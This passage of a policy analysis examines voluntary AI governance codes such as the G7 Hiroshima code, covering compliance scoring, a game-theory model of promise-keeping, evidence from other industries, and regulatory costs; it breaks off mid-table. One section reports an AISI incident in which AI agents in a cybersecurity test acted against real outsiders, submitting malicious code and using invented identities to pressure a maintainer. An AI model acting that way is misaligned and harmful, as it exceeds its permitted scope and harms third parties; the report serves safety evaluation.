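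In the *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Interim Compliance Report*, Hazra and Bisagni (2024) scored members on a promise to "increase trust across our digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian approaches. Seven members got +1 and Italy got 0, for an overall score of 94 per cent. Full marks required strong action on both halves of the promise. But because so many things can increase trust, Hazra and Bisagni accepted measures as different as certifying defence suppliers' cybersecurity and making online platforms pay for news.

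At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to try to "ensure" that AI supports inclusion and equal opportunities at work. Rudolph and MacKellar's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025) scored the members at 88 per cent for keeping this promise in the period up to December 2024, with France and Italy at 0. By May 2025 Italy had moved up to +1, and the overall score in Rudolph and MacKellar's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) was 94 per cent.

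Under the analysts' rules, a member needed at least four "strong actions" to score +1. One to three strong actions, or several weak ones such as attending meetings, earned a 0. Strong actions included funding research on how AI will change work, setting up retraining schemes and teaching children about AI. The analysts define "ensure" as making something certain to happen, but their score measures activity, which is much easier to count than results. A government could therefore get full marks without showing that anyone's opportunities had become more equal.

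Neither summit's list of scored promises included one about the G7 code, its reporting system or the testing of frontier models. The 94 per cent score is therefore not evidence that the Hiroshima AI Process was working. Nor would a high score on the leaders' 2025 statement, AI for Prosperity, be evidence of this, since that statement mostly concerned adoption.

### Rescoring a promise

In the final scoring of the 2024 promise, seven members got +1 and France got 0, an average of 0.875 across the eight members. Adding 1 and halving converts this to 0.9375, or 94 per cent. The only change between the interim and final reports was that one member moved by a single step, which shifted the result by about six percentage points because there are only eight members.

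Now suppose the scorer also requires a member to have started at least one of its strong actions after the summit to get +1. If, for illustration, four of the seven top scorers can show only programmes that were already running, those four drop to 0. Three members then have +1 and five have 0, so the average is 0.375 and the score is 69 per cent.

A still stricter scorer might ignore older programmes. The same four members would then have no qualifying actions and would each score −1. The total would be 3 − 4 = −1, for an average of −0.125 and a score of 44 per cent.

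| Rule | Members at +1 | At 0 | At −1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published rules | 7 | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| At least one strong action must be new | 3 | 5 | 0 | 69% |
| Only new actions count | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |

The governments have done the same things in all three rows, so anyone quoting a compliance score should also quote the rule for full marks. A drafter who wants a meaningful score later should write that rule into the promise.

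### Ways that scores mislead

Companies will usually score better on a code full of promises to join, support and discuss things than on one that asks them to delay a release. In Wang and colleagues' study, all 16 companies met the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government. Only seven belonged to a forum that clearly shared information about risks. Publishing the score for each promise, as Wang and colleagues did, at least lets readers see which promises earned easy points.

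Companies control most of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine companies and got five replies, and it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. For example, it lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on the company's own survey response. Scorers can also assume too readily that a programme covers AI. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake when Salesforce cited its bounty scheme as evidence that it had kept its White House promise. They withheld the point because the company had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

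Scores can give governments credit for what they would have done anyway. Canada's full marks for 2023 rest partly on the Online News Act, which makes platforms pay for news. The Act passed in June 2023, a month after the Hiroshima summit, but the government had introduced the bill in April 2022, so the summit promise cannot have been the reason for it.

Companies can also score well for doing what they would have done anyway. All 16 White House signatories published information about what their models could do, which they would probably have done without the pledge to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better, in which case the pledge may have changed the highest-scoring companies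 least.

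## Whether voluntary codes change behaviour

A developer that promises to red-team its models and does so has kept its promise, but the promise changed its behaviour only if it would otherwise have tested less, later or not at all. A broken promise can also change behaviour. A company might promise ten tests and run only six, but without the promise it would have run two.

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a voluntary code by comparing companies that joined with similar ones that did not, because nobody can observe what a company would have done if it hadn't joined. No one appears to have done this for the AI codes yet, so the best available guides are the theory of why anyone keeps an unenforceable promise and the record of voluntary codes in other industries.

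### Reasons to keep an unenforceable promise

Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010) describes coordination problems, in which everyone gains from following the same rule and nobody gains by abandoning it. Its example is a non-binding agreement under which 27 maritime authorities inspect ships in the same way. An agreed form for reporting AI incidents might work like this, but a promise to delay a profitable release would not, because each company would gain by breaking it.

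A government that breaks its word will find it harder to get anything in return for its next promise. Guzman and Meyer think that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking a soft commitment does. They argue that governments may still prefer soft commitments if they expect some breaches, because the lost reputation benefits nobody. A firm that breaks a contract and pays damages transfers money to the other side, but no state gains the credibility that another loses.

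Voluntary commitments may hold through reciprocity, when each side keeps its promise only because the other does. The United States signed the SALT II nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but never ratified it. President Reagan still announced that the United States would respect the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and for several years both did. Reciprocity works less well in large groups, because 60 countries are unlikely to abandon an agreement when one small member cheats.

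Abbott and Snidal argue that softer arrangements help states deal with uncertainty by letting them try a rule and revise it once they know more. Members also pick up methods from each other. Guzman and Meyer add that an influential state can depart from an outdated soft rule in the hope that others will follow. But a state or company can also depart from a rule merely because it finds it inconvenient.

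Companies may adopt voluntary codes to avoid stricter law. Video game publishers, for example, created their own age ratings to keep governments from regulating them, according to the OECD's *Soft law 2.0*. This motive lasts only as long as companies believe a government might act.

### When two rivals both keep a costly promise

Game theorists have a simple model of reciprocity between competitors. Suppose two developers have each promised to let outsiders test every new model for four weeks before release. In each round (one generation of models), a company can keep the promise or secretly skip the tests. Its profit depends on what both companies do:

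- **T, the temptation:** it skips the tests while its rival waits.
- **R, the reward:** both wait.
- **P, the punishment:** both skip.
- **S, the sucker's payoff:** it waits while its rival skips.

T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. If the companies met only once, each would do better by skipping, whatever the other did. But they will compete again, so each must also consider later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the value to a company today of a dollar of profit in the next round, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. It is low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

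Suppose each company keeps the promise until the other breaks it, and then skips the tests for good. A company that always keeps the promise earns R in every round, which is worth R ÷ (1 − δ) today. A company that breaks it earns T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as profitable when:

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The fraction divides the immediate gain from cheating by the amount the cheat's profit falls once its rival stops cooperating.

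Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 10, R is 6, P is 3 and S is 1, in hundreds of millions of dollars. A company then has reason to keep its promise if its discount factor is at least 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57. At 0.8, keeping the promise is worth $3 billion and breaking it $2.2 billion. At 0.5, keeping it is worth $1.2 billion and breaking it $1.3 billion, so an impatient company cheats. A developer that expects the next model to decide the whole race would have a very low discount factor.

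Now suppose a breach is hard to see. The company that waited notices that it has lost customers but cannot tell why, and it discovers the cheating with probability q in each round. The condition becomes:

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − R + q(R − P))

If the rival discovers one breach in four, the minimum rises to 0.84. A developer that has not signed causes a similar problem because it takes customers from anyone who waits, so the reward for keeping the promise might fall to 4 and the temptation to 9.

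| Situation | What changes | Minimum δ | Do companies with δ = 0.8 keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signed, and every breach is visible | Nothing | 0.57 | Yes |
| The rival discovers one breach in four | q = 0.25 | 0.84 | No |
| A third developer has not signed | R = 4, T = 9 | 0.83 | No |
| Governments will legislate if the promise fails | P = 2 | 0.50 | Yes |

If the outsider took so many customers that R fell below P, the minimum would exceed 1 and no amount of patience would be enough. The last row shows that a credible threat of law helps because it makes the breakdown of the voluntary system worse for the companies.

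The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two companies that expect each other to cheat will both cheat. In the model, each company also considers only its own profits, so the harm that an untested AI system might do to other people affects the company's choice only if someone makes the company pay for it.

### The chemical industry

The American chemical industry offers one of the best tests of a voluntary code, because its plants must report their toxic emissions to the government. The industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets and assessed their own progress, much as AI companies do under their safety frameworks. The association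 had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied the US chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were dirtier than average for their line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not help.

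Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the fall in members' pollution does not by itself show that the programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may also have turned public attention to non-members and pushed them to improve. In that case, a comparison between the two groups would understate its effect.

Later research found a worse effect on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and adjusted statistically for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

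But the same two economists found that the programme reduced accidents. Their main estimate, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), is a fall of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3 per cent. A different method gave a fall of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

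From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) found in preliminary results that members' emissions then fell relative to those of other plants, although they remained higher. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, which is easier to certify than good performance.

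### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. It then reports on its own progress every year, and nobody verifies the reports. The Compact's founders meant it to help companies learn from each other, so it is a good test of whether learning and shared norms are enough to change behaviour.

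*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using ratings by professional analysts. It separated "strengths", such as having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, from "concerns", such as heavy emissions or labour abuses among suppliers. It compared how companies' ratings changed after they joined the UN Global Compact with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years.

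Members gained strengths, mostly ones that are cheap to acquire. But the concerns recorded against them also increased, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation more than those recorded against non-members. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members benefited from the goodwill of being associated with the UN without making the expensive changes.

Only 42 of the companies were members, so a few bad cases could have influenced the result. Analysts may also have watched members more closely, although Berliner and Prakash tested for this and still found the pattern. Some earlier research was more favourable. One study of the world's 2,000 largest companies found that members were more likely to have human rights policies, but it did not account for the possibility that companies with such policies were more inclined to join.

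### Two successes, in banking and nuclear power

The Basel banking standards, which Guzman and Meyer class as soft law, have a better record. In 1988 a committee of central bankers and bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets to absorb losses. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999), a review for the same committee by Patricia Jackson and colleagues, reports that the average ratio at large banks in those countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996.

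Investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital, so the standard probably did not cause all of the rise. It spread to nearly every country with international banks. But even a commitment that changes conduct can fail to produce the safety its drafters wanted. Many banks that met the required ratios still needed rescuing in the 2008 financial crisis, because the formula treated some very risky assets as safe.

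The American nuclear industry is the other example. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox cite research by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its findings on a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

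In both successful cases, regulators with legal power backed the voluntary text. The members of the Basel committee supervised banks themselves and could make the 8 per cent ratio binding at home. American and British supervisors had also suggested they might apply their own standard to foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York or London. Nuclear companies knew that the regulator could close a plant. They also faced little competition from each other, so a company that took more care did not lose customers to the others.

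Andrew King similarly argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have clear and impartial checks, and include a forum for revising the rules.

Too much enforcement may also discourage voluntary cooperation. *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, by Scott and Stephan, cites studies of private contracts in which the threat of punishment seems to have this effect. An AI company that freely tells its rivals about near misses might stop if each report could lead to a fine. This is a good reason to protect honest incident reports from punishment, but a much weaker reason to leave a promise about pre-release testing unchecked, because a company that breaks that promise would not want to disclose it anyway.

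### How many AI programmes have any enforcement

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University surveyed AI soft law from 2001 to the end of 2019 and found 634 programmes. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30 per cent of these, or roughly 190, publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

Even this figure is generous, because training staff, setting up an internal committee or allocating a budget all count as mechanisms. Few of the programmes seem able to detect a company breaking its commitments. Nearly 80 per cent are statements of principles or recommendations and strategies, and only 16 are certification or similar voluntary schemes.

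The survey ended before governments and companies wrote the frontier AI codes, so it does not cover them. The G7 code would probably count among the 30 per cent today because it has a reporting questionnaire, although nobody verifies the answers. Drafters should therefore ask what a mechanism would detect, and what would happen next, before relying on it.

### What the AI codes have probably changed

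Twelve companies published safety frameworks after Seoul, and only three of them had published one before. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline, and that timing is hard to explain without the Seoul promise. But the EU was also asking for a framework in drafts of its code of practice at the time. Some companies might have written one within a year anyway, in which case the Seoul promise led them to write it sooner and make it public.

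Britain's interest in testing came before the Bletchley summit. It had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023, more than six months earlier. The summits probably did more to spread the idea of government testing institutes. Japan and Canada set up institutes in 2024, and joint tests would have been harder to arrange without the network of institutes formed after the Seoul summit.

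Developers now describe dangerous capabilities, thresholds and safeguards in similar terms, which makes their policies much easier to compare. Coordination should produce this sort of change, because using the same words takes a company almost no effort.

Other practices would have continued without any code. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and the G7 began its work on generative AI only later. Companies would also protect their model weights, because the weights are valuable.

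The codes probably have the least effect on decisions about release, where the promise is expensive to keep and outsiders see little. Several companies have since weakened their pledges to pause, and based on the game above, one would expect the reason to be competition from less careful rivals. No company appears to have said publicly that it held back a model because of the Seoul commitments. The codes have therefore probably changed what companies publish more than what they are willing to release.

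### A study that could measure the effect

A better estimate would start with model releases, because there are far more releases than companies. A researcher could list every major release since 2022, including those from developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. For each release, the researcher would record whether a safety report came out on the same day, which dangers the report covered and how long outside evaluators had access to the model.

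Suppose the share of releases with a report published the same day rose from 40 to 70 per cent among signatories after Seoul, and from 20 to 45 per cent among non-signatories. Signatories would have improved by 30 percentage points and non-signatories by 25, so the estimated effect of signing would be only five points.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories could give a wrong estimate of a code's effect. Companies that sign may already have been changing their practices at a different rate, non-signatories may copy them, and new laws may affect the two groups differently. A researcher could partly address these problems by comparing practices within the same company. If a signatory improved as much on practices it had not promised to change as on those it had, the promise was probably not the reason.

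The OECD could run a cleaner experiment on verification. If the organisations that have pledged to use its questionnaire agreed, it could choose half of them at random and warn them that an auditor would check several answers in their next report. Auditors would later check answers to the same questions from both halves. If the warned organisations gave more accurate answers or had fixed more of their weak practices, the prospect of an audit would be the likely cause.

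### Do voluntary codes delay legislation?

Critics worry that a voluntary code lets a government look active while it puts off a law. A minister can ask parliament to wait to see whether the code works, and companies can argue that legislation would duplicate what they already do. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding rules often work against each other in practice, although most scholars treat them as alternatives or complements.

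Companies have sometimes adopted voluntary codes in the hope of delaying regulation. Vidovic and colleagues note that the chemical industry created Responsible Care both to improve its public image and in anticipation of stricter regulation. A weak code can also become the standard that companies defend when legislators propose tougher rules.

Defenders reply that a code makes later legislation easier by giving legislators definitions, showing which tests are practical and getting companies used to producing evidence. Several AI laws have already drawn on voluntary commitments. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* also defends soft law as perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others", since the alternative to a code may be nothing at all.

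Evidence from the chemical industry gives some support to each side. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13 per cent of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. The code did not prevent regulation, but these figures do not show whether regulation would have come sooner without it. The evidence on pollution suggests that the wait for regulation did some harm.

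Whether a voluntary AI code delays legislation depends on whether a government was already planning a law. The G7 code did not stop the EU from adopting its AI Act in 2024. Most other G7 governments had no bill on frontier models close to passing in 2023, so the code probably caused little delay at first. The argument that codes delay legislation becomes stronger as the years pass and governments learn which promises companies keep. A government that treats a code as a reason never to legislate also weakens the code, because companies no longer have to fear the consequences of breaking it.

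## Weighing safety and rights against the cost to innovation

Negotiators who agree that AI carries risks still disagree about how much a code should require of developers, because they have different worries. Some worry that rules will hold back useful products, while others worry that a powerful model will cause an irreversible accident or attack. Rights groups point to discrimination and invasions of privacy that people already suffer. Many poorer countries worry most that they will never get access to the technology.

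### The case for lighter rules

The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, made the best-known version of this case at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the final statement. He told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that shares his view, quotes his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

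The simplest argument is that a rule delaying a useful model by six months also delays whatever people would have done with it, such as finding a drug or running a small business more cheaply. These losses are easy to overlook because the people who would have benefited never find out.

Vance also argued that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents", since start-ups often can't afford the lawyers that large companies can. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, he said the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meant endless compliance costs for smaller firms. PYMNTS's *Vance* reports that he urged scepticism when established companies ask for safety rules.

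Open-weight developers complain that once they publish a model's weights, they can't watch how people use the model or switch it off. A duty to monitor users or recall a faulty model could amount to a ban on publishing weights, even though researchers study these models and small firms adapt them cheaply. The G7 digital ministers took up part of this concern in May 2026, when they called openness "a cornerstone of technological leadership and innovation".

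The last argument is that if democracies slow down, China will take the lead. R Street warns that regulation would weaken Western companies and let autocratic governments fill the gap. But China also regulates AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that it has had specific requirements for public generative AI services since August 2023.

The United States took the argument further at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, its representative warned that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The reasoning is presumably that a government could control a handful of licensed developers more easily than hundreds of independent ones. He also called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called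 'existential risks'" ideological fixations. That year, the United States also told the UN's disarmament committee that UN efforts to control AI were "counterproductive".

American business groups agree. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". The G7's "pro-innovation approach" is milder than Vance's, because its ministers also describe secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for innovation and adoption. The ministers offered no evidence for this claim, and Vance offered little for the opposite view. He attributed America's lead in AI investment to its open regulatory environment, but the United States also has the deepest capital markets and the leading chip designers.

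### The case for safety rules

A developer profits from releasing a model early, but strangers bear most of the loss if the model helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers. Competition therefore gives companies too little reason to test for the hazards that the G7 code lists. Some mistakes are also permanent, since nobody can recall a stolen or published model. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people". At the same meeting, the UK's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that "superintelligence is on the horizon".

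This argument can justify expensive precautions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that waiting four weeks for safety tests costs society $400 million in delayed benefits, and that the tests might prevent an attack causing $1 trillion of damage. The wait is worthwhile if the tests lower the chance of the attack by more than 1 in 2,500. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to wait, because one thinks the tests lower the risk by 1 in 100 and the other by 1 in a million.

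One of the hazards became less theoretical in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

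AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the public would not encounter the models in this form. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to treat them as unsolvable by permitted means. The incident therefore doesn't show how often models would behave like this in ordinary use.

AISI's October follow-up (2026) makes it harder to attribute the behaviour entirely to the test conditions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was strongest in Mythos 5, though models from other companies gave similar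 results.

This is good evidence for testing models before release and for covering their use inside companies and laboratories. But opponents of compulsory testing can also cite it, because a safety test exposed outsiders to the risk. AISI has responded by tightening limits on internet access and monitoring its tests live, which will probably make evaluations more expensive. A drafter who asks companies to admit independent evaluators should also ask the evaluators to keep the models contained.

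### The case for enforceable rights

Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased AI system gets nothing from a company's promise to the G7. "Voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights," CAIDP told G7 leaders in June 2025. It made four demands:

- ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention
- ban AI uses that violate human rights, and require developers to shut down systems that evade human control
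- set standards for transparency, human oversight and people's ability to contest decisions, covering every AI system that affects rights
- adopt the recommendations of the G7's data protection authorities

CAIDP's position is stronger on remedies than on timing. Laws can let courts order compensation, which a code cannot do, but most G7 governments would need years to pass them. As a smaller step in the meantime, Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest adding specific redress mechanisms for AI harms to the G7 code. A company could, for example, promise to have a person review any complaint within 30 days. That would mainly help people whose complaints the company accepts.

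Critics also object to what the code leaves out. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) compared the main international AI texts and found that neither the G7's guiding principles nor its code of conduct mentions gender. The code also does not recommend diverse development teams. UNESCO's Recommendation has a policy area on gender, the Council of Europe's convention refers to gender equality, and the OECD's Principles mention gender once.

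The harm is well documented. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool in 2018 after finding that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's organisations. The same year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

The code already lists bias and discrimination among the risks to test for, which arguably covers women without naming them. Naming a group still helps, because developers then know which results to report. Buolamwini and Gebru found the problem by separating error rates by group, and a single average would have hidden it. The G7's ministers have since mentioned women in other texts, but these did not change the code. In December 2025 the G7 promised to increase women's share of the AI workforce, and in May 2026 it noted that sexualised AI images may particularly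 harm girls and young women.

### Do extreme risks crowd out everyday ones?

Some rights advocates fear that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from discrimination, privacy and working conditions. A related problem, according to Cupać, is that risk-based texts tend to focus on separate, measurable harms, so they can miss thousands of small disadvantages that add up. This approach is much better suited to testing whether an AI system helps with bioweapons than to testing whether AI recruitment is slowly making a profession more male.

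People seem able to worry about AI catastrophe and AI's immediate harms at the same time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants were initially more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

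Governments have limited staff and limited space in a declaration, so they may have to choose between addressing severe risks and protecting rights, even though the public does not. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Severe risks clearly displaced rights there, at least within one agency. But a focus on growth can displace both, as when the US representative at the Security Council dismissed social equity and existential risk in the same sentence.

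Labour gets the least attention. None of the G7 code's eleven actions deals with job losses or working conditions, so a developer could follow all of them while its customers used its models to replace or closely monitor their staff. Employers mostly make those decisions, so a code for developers is not well suited to governing them.

### Access for developing countries

At the same Security Council debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of the world's capacity for storing and processing data. He said Africa wants to avoid being left behind but refuses to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

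Like the innovation camp, these countries want more AI soon, but several also asked for rules. Panama called for an international regulatory framework to ensure equal access, and Sierra Leone wanted one to limit the power that a few countries and companies hold over everyone else.

The United States plans to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. This could bring computing power to poor countries much faster than a UN agreement would, but it would also leave them dependent on a supplier whose government can have models switched off abroad.

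Access also means models that work properly for the people using them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the council that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English. A code that asked developers to test in more languages would serve access, rights and safety. That is one reason to take the language promise made in New Delhi seriously, even though it was modest.

### What regulation has cost elsewhere

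The best evidence that rules can hold back innovation comes from French labour law. A French company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and meet other duties. Economists can study the effect of these rules by comparing firms with 49 employees to firms with 50, which are otherwise much alike.

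Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms producing innovations drops sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. When demand grew in the countries a firm exported to, the firm usually innovated more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to become large enough for the rules to apply.

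In an economic model, the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by an estimated 5.7 per cent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the estimated loss comes from larger firms, because the rules make further growth less profitable for them.

However, Aghion and colleagues found that the damage was confined to incremental patents and did not extend to radical innovation, probably because a firm with a major invention expects to grow far past 50 employees and isn't deterred by the threshold. If AI works the same way, rules would discourage small improvements more than breakthroughs. The study covers duties to employees, which differ a good deal from duties to test a product.

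The GDPR is a closer comparison for AI. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimate that consumers lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run.

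The missing apps seem to have included good ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent. It adds that apps became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on that privacy, so their figures measure the GDPR's harm to innovation but not whether the gain in privacy justified it.

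Some evidence also supports Vance's point about incumbents. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg report in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent for European visitors soon after the GDPR took effect. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The result is short-run, but it is what one would expect if customers see large suppliers as legally safer.

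### What AI rules might cost

Cost estimates for AI rules are much weaker than the evidence on apps. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two estimates for the EU's AI Act, which are up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17 per cent on top of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also cites the €400,000 figure, but only for some types of system. Both figures are forecasts rather than measurements of actual spending.

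The 17 per cent figure comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission. Three of its researchers, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, later explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that it applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. Companies already doing some of that work would pay less. So it makes little sense to apply the figure to the whole AI industry, as some opponents of the Act have done.

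*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would cost the largest developers a small fraction of what they spend on development. That is plausible, since a company that can pay for a very large training run can also pay for a compliance team. But the estimate is reasoned from proportions rather than measured, and it doesn't include the cost of delay.

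No organisation appears to have published what its report under the G7 code cost. The first reports varied greatly in length, so the cost probably did too. The OECD could find out cheaply by asking each organisation how many staff hours its report took. After a year or two, negotiators could base their arguments on those figures.

### Whether trust and common rules raise adoption

The G7 claims that trustworthy AI encourages adoption, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly presents strong safety standards as a way to make an economy more competitive. The G7's claim is plausible, but surveys give it only limited support. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that about 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Many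 people therefore use AI without trusting it, though they might use it for more important things if they did.

Better evidence comes from ISO 9000, a family of voluntary international standards for quality management. *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), by Ann Terlaak and Andrew King, tracked American factories over 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to judge suppliers. Hospitals and banks buying AI have a similar problem, because they can't easily inspect the model. But ISO certification depends on an outside auditor, so these results support verified Hiroshima reports more than the current unverified ones.

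Common rules can also save money directly. If regulators in Tokyo, Paris and Ottawa accept the same test result, the developer pays for the test once. Habuka and Socol de la Osa make this case for interoperable rules among G7 countries. Developers save money only if governments accept the common rules in place of their own, since adding them to the existing paperwork would raise costs.

### From binding rules to voluntary ones

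Results on the GDPR and French labour law apply only partly to the G7 code, because no company has to join it. A start-up that finds the cost too high can stay out and keep selling its product, so a voluntary code is very unlikely to drive a third of products off the market. A firm also would not stay at 49 employees to avoid a questionnaire it can ignore. For the same reason, a voluntary code is unlikely to bring benefits as large as those of the GDPR, which made apps less intrusive.

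The code can become compulsory in practice for some firms. If public buyers accept only suppliers that report under it, a firm that depends on government contracts has to report. Private customers could have the same effect if they come to treat the OECD's listing as a mark of safety. Few small firms have reported so far. If the cost keeps them away, the reputational benefit will go mainly to large firms, and Vance's complaint about incumbents would apply even to a voluntary code.

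Only the companies that keep their promises bear the costs of a voluntary code. Even a code with a low total cost can therefore be expensive for the most careful developer, which then has good reason to prefer a law.

### The same report for a start-up and a leading laboratory

Suppose an annual safety report costs every developer $200,000 in staff time and legal advice, whatever its size. The table shows how this would affect four invented companies, first if all of them have to report and then if only those spending at least $100 million a year do.

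| Developer | Annual spending | Report as a share of spending | Share with a $100 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
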